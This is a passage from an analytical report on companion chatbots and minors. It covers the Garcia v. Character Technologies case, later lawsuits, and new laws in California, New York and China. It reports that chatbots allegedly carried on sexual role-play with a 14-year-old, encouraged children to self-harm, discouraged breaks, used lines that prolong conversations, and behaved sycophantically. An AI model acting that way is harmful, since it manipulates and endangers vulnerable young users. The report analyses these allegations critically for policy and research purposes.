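Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, co-wrote a research paper on LaMDA, a chatbot they had worked on at Google, that was published before Character.AI launched in September 2022. The complaint quotes the paper's warning that people tend to treat a program that behaves like a person as if it were one, even when they know it isn't, and may confide in it when it seems to confide in them. The founders therefore knew that human-like design affects people, but the passage doesn't show that they expected it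 to hurt children.

The complaint also cites a press report that Google refused to release an earlier chatbot because it "didn't meet the company's AI principles around safety and fairness". This supports the claim that Google had doubts about the technology, but not necessarily that it was worried about children becoming attached to it.

### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

Character Technologies said it cared deeply about its users' safety, according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's website. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports that Google denied any part in developing Character.AI's products. In court, the defendants argued mainly that the law barred the case even if Garcia's factual claims were true. In its motion, quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Character Technologies relied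 on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. The company said courts had consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of these arguments in her *Order* (2025). At that stage, a judge has to assume that the complaint's factual claims are true, so the order decided only whether Garcia could continue her lawsuit.

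| Question | Garcia | Defendants | Ruling, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot's output protected speech? | No | Yes | Left open |
| Can the company rely on its users' free-speech rights? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the app a product, so that product liability law applies? | Yes | No, it is a service | Yes, but only for defects in its design |
| Did the defendants have a duty of care? | Yes | No | Garcia had alleged enough to support one |
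| Did they intentionally inflict emotional distress on Garcia? | Yes | No | Claim dismissed |

Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller defend young men's right to buy beer. But the defendants also had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. They compared it to characters in video games and conversations on social media, but Conway thought they had not explained how it was similar. The First Amendment protects games because they communicate ideas, and she was not sure that a language model's output does so in the relevant sense. She cited an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

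Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she added the qualifier "at this stage". Courthouse News overstated her decision when it reported a ruling that language models are not speech.

Free-speech advocates objected even to that ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong. Their view is reasonable, since people choose how to train and instruct a character, and its user takes in ideas much as a novel's reader does. But even if a higher court agreed, part of a case like Garcia's might survive, because a missing age check is not speech.

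Conway made a similar distinction when she allowed the product liability claims. Garcia could sue over design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas or expressions in the app. This distinction is hard to apply to emotional language. "Uhm" is arguably a mannerism, but "I love you" is both a result of the company's design choices and something a character expresses.

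### A settlement without a verdict

A court filing on 7 January 2026 disclosed that Garcia had reached a settlement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before any jury heard the case. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Kang (2026), in *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits*, reports that the settled suits concerned injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers.

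The agreement was "in principle", and the filings contained neither its terms nor an admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the two sides 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

The settlement supports neither side's account. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won. A family may settle to avoid reliving a death in court. Because the case settled, nobody cross-examined the experts or the company's engineers about what had caused Sewell's decline.

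### Cases in late 2026

State governments were still suing Character Technologies. JCOTS lists a suit filed by Kentucky in January 2026, which alleges that the company used addictive design to hook minors, and one filed by Pennsylvania in May over a character that called itself a doctor of psychiatry. A newly unredacted version of Kentucky's complaint alleges that in 2025 characters encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi couldn't get the characters to do this in October 2026, but the company had added safety measures by then, so the test is weak evidence about the earlier product.

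The company filed for bankruptcy that month, which normally pauses private lawsuits but often lets states keep enforcing consumer protection laws. Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to ensure that any sale protected children and users' privacy. Their filing was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection to a sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says the states' investigation had identified "potential" violations, which is weaker than a court's finding.

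By late November, state attorneys general were trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning its users' chat histories, which officials say include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories*). A child who confides in a character because it seems to remember may not realise that the messages could outlast the company and that its creditors could want to sell them.

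OpenAI faces more cases. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his death. JCOTS counted five wrongful death suits against the company by that November. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT leads people to believe it has clinical expertise. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

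These are all allegations, and counting them exaggerates how much independent evidence there is. The eight states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the states' complaints.

### Company records and the federal inquiry

According to Bot Mutiny, Kentucky's complaint cites company records that showed more than 21.6 million American accounts. This gives some idea of the product's reach, but one person can have more than one account. Sewell's mother says in her complaint that he set up a new email address so that he could open another account.

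Garcia told the Senate that Shazeer, a company founder, had bragged on podcasts that the product was meant to "replace your mom", not Google. The remark may have been a joke, and it is much weaker evidence than a document that sets a goal for the product. The research papers from Chai and Meta are better evidence that companies deliberately pursue engagement.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and SpaceXAI. According to JCOTS, the FTC wanted to know how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots, how they limit children's use of them and the harm to children, and what they tell parents about the risks. Receiving an order doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. Such an inquiry could be more useful to researchers than another lawsuit,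 because a regulator can ask for information that companies don't publish and can ask about all of a company's young users, including those who came to no harm.

### What a single case can show

Saved messages can show that a product failed in a particular way. If the transcripts in Garcia's complaint are authentic, Character.AI carried on sexual role-play with a boy who had given his age. That would be a serious failure however common it is, and it would show that such failures can occur in ordinary use, without a researcher trying to provoke them.

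One case can't show how often this happens, or whether the child would have lived without the chatbot. Suppose that 2 million teenagers use companions, and that 6 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a given year even if chatbots didn't exist. The expected number of deaths among users would be

2,000,000 × 0.00006 = 120

Some of these 120 teenagers would have written to a chatbot about their despair, and their families would find the messages. If chatbots raised the risk by 10%, there would be 132 deaths, and no one could tell from the messages alone which 12 were the extra ones. Chatbots might also talk some teenagers out of suicide, but their families would have no reason to sue.

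According to the complaint, Sewell had been doing well and declined soon after he began using Character.AI, as one would expect if the chatbot harmed him. But depression often begins at about that age, and the panel studies suggest that unhappy people turn to chatbots. An illness could have drawn him to Daenerys, and the conversations could then have made it worse.

### Who is responsible

Philosophers disagree with some of the industry's defenders about whether a company is to blame for what its chatbot writes. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by Voinea, Register and colleagues, starts from the idea that people treat chatbots as fictional characters. Like readers of novels, users can be deeply moved without believing that the character is real. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, but few people would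 hold Goethe responsible for them, so it isn't obvious why a chatbot company should be held responsible.

Voinea and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and they could have done something to prevent it. Goethe could not watch his readers' reactions or rewrite the copies they owned, but the company behind Captain Rowan can monitor his conversations and change his instructions. It can't predict every reply, but it can foresee that some teenagers will become dependent on him or confide suicidal thoughts.

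They add that companies make the fiction "leaky". A novel has chapters and an ending, whereas a chatbot character remembers the user, may write that it has missed them, and appears in a window that looks like a chat with a friend. A company that makes fiction harder to tell from reality can't put all the blame on users who confuse the two, especially if those users are children.

The paper quotes a newspaper article for the opposing view, that the accusations are "a moral panic based on shaky evidence" or a way for lawyers to make money. Voinea and colleagues don't really answer the point about evidence. Their two conditions determine who is responsible when a chatbot leads to harm, but sceptics doubt that the chatbots led to harm in the first place.

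Control is also less complete than their argument suggests. They concede that monitoring often misses sarcasm, idioms and meanings that depend on context, and the meaning of "come home" depends on context. Better monitoring would also require software to examine children's most private messages more closely.

Users write many of the characters and steer the conversations, but this shifts less responsibility away from the company than it might seem to. When a character has only a brief description, the company's model still supplies most of what the character says, and a 14-year-old is poorly placed to take responsibility for the rest.

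Separating blame for a death from blame for taking a risk resolves some of the disagreement. A driver who speeds past a school is to blame for speeding, even if nobody can show that driving slowly would have prevented a crash. Similarly, a company that allows sexual role-play with a 14-year-old is to blame for allowing it, whatever caused his death. To win damages for the death, Garcia would have had to prove that the company's conduct caused it.

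Voinea and colleagues argue that if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them, the responsible choice may be to restrict or withdraw a chatbot. They don't expect companies to prevent every harm. Applying their standard requires knowing how common the harms are, which is hard to learn from lawsuits.

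## Limits on minors' use and evidence that they work

Researchers still disagree, but 16 American states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect in 2027. Several states have concentrated on children because a White House order discouraging states from regulating AI exempts child safety.

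| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main provisions for minors |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | AI disclosure, break reminders, limits on sexual content |
| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed in September; most duties start in July 2027 | Memory off by default, time limits, restrictions on relational behaviour |
| New York, S. 9051-B | Signed in October; starts in January 2027 | Bans twelve kinds of chatbot feature |
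| China, interim measures | In force since July 2026 | No virtual partners or relatives, a separate mode for minors |
| US Congress, KIDS Act | Had passed the House by August | AI disclosure, break reminders, crisis resources |
| US Congress, GUARD Act | Introduced | No AI companions for minors |

The strictest American rules have not started, so nobody can measure their effect on children yet. For now, evidence must come from companies' own restrictions, China's first months under its rules, and research on individual chatbot features.

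### Closing character chat to minors

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat on 25 November 2025. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, argues that the site's age limits are easy to get round because people can sign up with a false age. Its evidence is partly anecdotal, including TikTok videos in which young people share characters and funny conversations, and seems to predate the change. Such videos can show that some teenagers get in, but not how many stayed, moved to another app or stopped.

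Namvarpour and colleagues analysed teenagers' Reddit posts, some of which describe losing support because of age limits. One user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another wanted platforms to set sensible limits for younger users and block sexual material. These posts can't show how common such feelings were, and the team didn't measure distress before and after a restriction.

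China has since introduced limits on a much larger scale. Its rules ban virtual partners and relatives for all minors and require a guardian's consent before under-14s use other human-like services, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules respond to a concern that young people will withdraw from real relationships. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI". Their answers don't show whether they saw less of their friends.

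Adults in China may still have a virtual partner, but the rules forbid services from inducing emotional dependence in anyone. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, responded by closing user-built personas with ten days' notice. On the social platform Rednote, some people mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years, and some parents were relieved.

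The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also suspend a service, which may explain why the companies were so cautious. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed its users to another of its apps, Maoxiang, which still offers personas to adults. Smaller apps also kept their personas. Closing one product may therefore lead more users to switch apps than to stop talking to characters, although Just Security gives no figures on how many moved.

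Grief after a shutdown is evidence of attachment, but it isn't enough to tell whether the shutdown was a mistake. A user could be miserable for a week and better off three months later, or could lose their only source of comfort. ChatGPT users in the American trial became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks, but hardly any of them had used it as a companion. The teenager who had a panic attack during an outage might react very differently to losing access. Namvarpour and colleagues cite proposals to give users advance notice, help with the transition and a copy of their chat history. These seem worth adopting even if most users recover quickly.

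### Age checks

Rules for minors work only if companies know who is a minor. Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone children's protections. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that phones and computers will collect the user's age when someone sets up an account, then send each app the user's age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). The California State Senate calls this signal "privacy protective", since the chatbot company doesn't need to see an identity document. But if a parent enters the wrong age, or a child borrows an adult's tablet, every app will receive the wrong age range.

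The signal may also be unavailable when someone uses a chatbot through a web browser. In that case the company needs another way to determine the user's age. California's proposed regulations would accept facial analysis or government identification, but not a user's own statement. New York will accept a user's statement only if the user claims to be a minor. Companies there must offer at least two methods, one of which either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

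China's experience suggests that minors can get past even strict checks. Apps such as Maoxiang can require a phone number or national ID number, but minors use an adult's, according to Just Security. Checks can also drive away people who would have accepted the restrictions. One user in the Reddit posts had already been placed in a restricted mode, but left when the platform asked to verify their face because they feared being hacked or identified.

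Companies can instead guess users' ages from what they write. The classifier that Namvarpour and colleagues used on single Reddit posts missed about a quarter of those written by teenagers. A company with months of conversations could probably do better, but it would have to analyse those conversations.

Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes on a large service. Suppose an app has a million users, 200,000 of them minors, and its check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 20,000 minors and restrict 40,000 adults until they proved their age. A company can flag fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence before flagging someone as a minor, but it will then miss more minors.

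### Reminders and time limits

California's SB 243 requires companies to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. Someone who uses a chatbot for a few minutes a day, as adults in the trial by MIT and OpenAI did, would never see one of these reminders. The teenager who reported 89 hours of screen time in a week would see about four a day. The reminders would reach the right person in that case, but someone who has repeatedly deleted and reinstalled an app already knows that they use it too much.

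China's rules call for reminders after two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins interprets this as applying to users who show signs of excessive dependence, while Just Security says it applies to everyone. If software has to detect dependence before sending reminders, some dependent users will not get them.

Reminders that a chatbot is AI can help users who have been misled, but many teenagers who are attached to a chatbot already know it is AI. Experiments with robots suggest that telling these teenagers the character has no feelings might help more than an "AI" label.

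Time limits restrict use without having to persuade anyone. Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The daily limit would cut the 89-hour week to 14 hours if all of it was spent on one company's chatbots. But each company counts only the time spent on its own chatbots, so a teenager who has used up the allowance on one app can open another company's.

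The time limit could also restrict schoolwork. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general assistants, because it applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A girl who spends two hours revising chemistry with such an assistant may have no time left to ask it anything else that day. The law also appears to remove SB 243's break reminders in January 2027, six months before its own time limits start.

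### What a chatbot may say to a child

New York bans companion features outright for minors, while California requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against a list of behaviours. Both laws would change Rowan's reply about the girl's chemistry test.

| Rowan's words | Allowed in California from July 2027? | Allowed in New York from January 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| "My heart sank when I read that." | No, it claims an emotion | No, it suggests human emotion |
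| "after you sat up with those flashcards on Sunday" | Only if a parent turns memory on | Probably not, it uses a personal matter from an earlier session |
| "I wouldn't want to see anyone either" | Probably | Probably not, it gives a personal opinion |
| "I keep wondering what your mum will say." | Probably | Unclear |

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) also covers any output suggesting that the chatbot is a "fictional individual or character that is human". Read literally, this would ban Rowan for anyone under 18, and it would seem to ban educational characters such as Noel, the twelve-year-old with low vision. New York has therefore come close to banning human characters for minors, although it still allows plainer chatbots.

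ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who calls the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". It also quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection group, who questions where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Because penalties reach $25,000 per violation, a cautious company may stop its chatbot from expressing harmless sympathy as well as from manipulating users. Courts may also have to decide whether such rules infringe users' right to receive speech.

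A simple safety prompt worked well in tests by Mock's team, which suggests that companies can follow many of these limits if they choose to. But ChatGPT's teen mode still told a tester, "You don't have to stop talking to me", which might well break California's rule against discouraging breaks.

The benefit to children is less certain. If teenagers react like the adults in the British trial, banning emotional language will slightly weaken their attachment without making most of them happier. It could still protect a vulnerable minority, even if the average result doesn't show it. Teenagers might also stop using a blander chatbot, since few of the adolescents who compared two written styles preferred the transparent one.

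Neither American list clearly covers "I want to say one more thing", the line that kept adults chatting longest after they said goodbye, because it contains no claim of feeling, flattery or mention of a relationship. China's rules address it more directly by requiring the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and banning further conversation that obstructs the exit. This rule has the most direct experimental support of all these restrictions on conversation, although the experiments involved adults and the extra time was short.

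### Turning memory off

Under Adam's Law, a chatbot can't use a child's earlier conversations in later ones unless a parent allows it. From the age of 16, teenagers can return to a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them, and memory can be on by default if the company has effective safeguards. The wording implies that even reopening an old chat may count as memory for younger children. Rowan might then have to start each day with no memory of the girl, who is fifteen.

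Limiting chatbots' memory probably won't reduce minors' use much, since memory didn't make a chatbot more engaging to adults in a British trial. It may also upset teenagers who are already attached to a character.

Sycophancy is a better reason for the rule, because a memory profile made several models more likely to side with the user. Privacy is another reason, as the attempt to auction Character.AI's chat histories shows. Adam's Law separately bans companies from selling personal information they collect from children through a companion chatbot.

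Limiting a chatbot's memory can also endanger minors. New York bars chatbots from using information about a minor's mental health that they obtained more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. On a literal reading, if a girl wrote about suicide on Monday, the chatbot could not take that into account when she sent an ambiguous message on Wednesday. Sewell Setzer's last exchange was similarly ambiguous. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue regulations under the law and should clarify this point first.

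### Crisis referral

SB 243 already requires companies to refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Adam's Law adds a duty when a company finds a credible and imminent threat to a child. The company must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988, the American suicide helpline. It must tell the child about any alert, and an alert doesn't fulfill the duty if it would put the child at risk of serious harm. In China, providers must contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone's life is in danger.

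Eight months after SB 243 took effect, ChatGPT omitted a crisis hotline from most of the replies that Common Sense Media's psychiatrists thought needed a crisis resource. The law's duty begins when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, and some of the prompts concerned other mental health problems, so this result doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. But meeting that duty depends on software recognising suicidal thoughts, and the models that Mock's team tested often missed indirect signs.

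Referral counts don't measure whether teenagers call the helpline or whether the call helps. A teenager who expects the app to alert a parent may confide less or switch to an app without alerts. Whether this happens often enough to outweigh the benefit of alerts depends partly on how many false alarms parents receive.

### A ban, a redesign or open access

Supporters of a ban think children shouldn't have simulated relationships at all. The GUARD Act would keep minors off AI companions. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), written for an earlier version of the New York bill, is narrower and targets features that "simulate companionship". Just Security argues that a product designed to create dependence can harm people of any age, even if it never says anything dangerous. If that is right, better crisis filters won't prevent that harm.

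JCOTS prefers to regulate design. It suggests that all chatbots limit sycophancy and exclude emulated empathy and romance by default, so that users have to opt in to these features. Parents could adjust the settings for minors, who vary too much in age and maturity for one rule to suit them all. JCOTS admits that these solutions are untested. UNICEF likewise wants regulation to prevent harm rather than react to it, with governments, companies, parents and schools sharing responsibility.

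Business groups emphasise what children would lose. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argues that an earlier version of the New York bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones. In California, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that an early draft of Adam's Law could impose duties towards adults. These groups have a commercial interest in access, but some teenagers also say that chatbots help them through hard moments. People who share that view could favour open access with parental controls and clear information, which is largely the KIDS Act's approach.

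These positions rest on different guesses about what teenagers would do without the companion. A ban could help a teenager who would otherwise call a friend or go to sleep, even if the chatbot never says anything harmful, but it could make things worse for one who would otherwise have nobody to talk to or would find a less careful app. Redesign makes most sense if a plainer chatbot would still comfort teenagers and remove most of the risk.

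The staggered start of the new laws gives researchers a chance to find out. They could survey teenagers in New York and in a state without such a law, before January 2027 and again in June. The estimated effect of New York's law on loneliness would be

(New York after − New York before) − (other state after − other state before)

If average loneliness fell from 4.0 to 3.7 in New York and from 4.0 to 3.9 in the other state, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.2 points. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that changed loneliness equally in both states, such as the end of winter. The comparison would fail if companies gave every American teenager the New York version, which may be cheaper than running two versions.

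California's law will produce some evidence because it requires companies to undergo independent audits. The audit reports will be confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them starting in 2028. In Congress, the proposed SAFE BOTs Act would fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also block states from passing laws on the same matters, which would remove many of the differences between states that researchers could use to learn which rules work.
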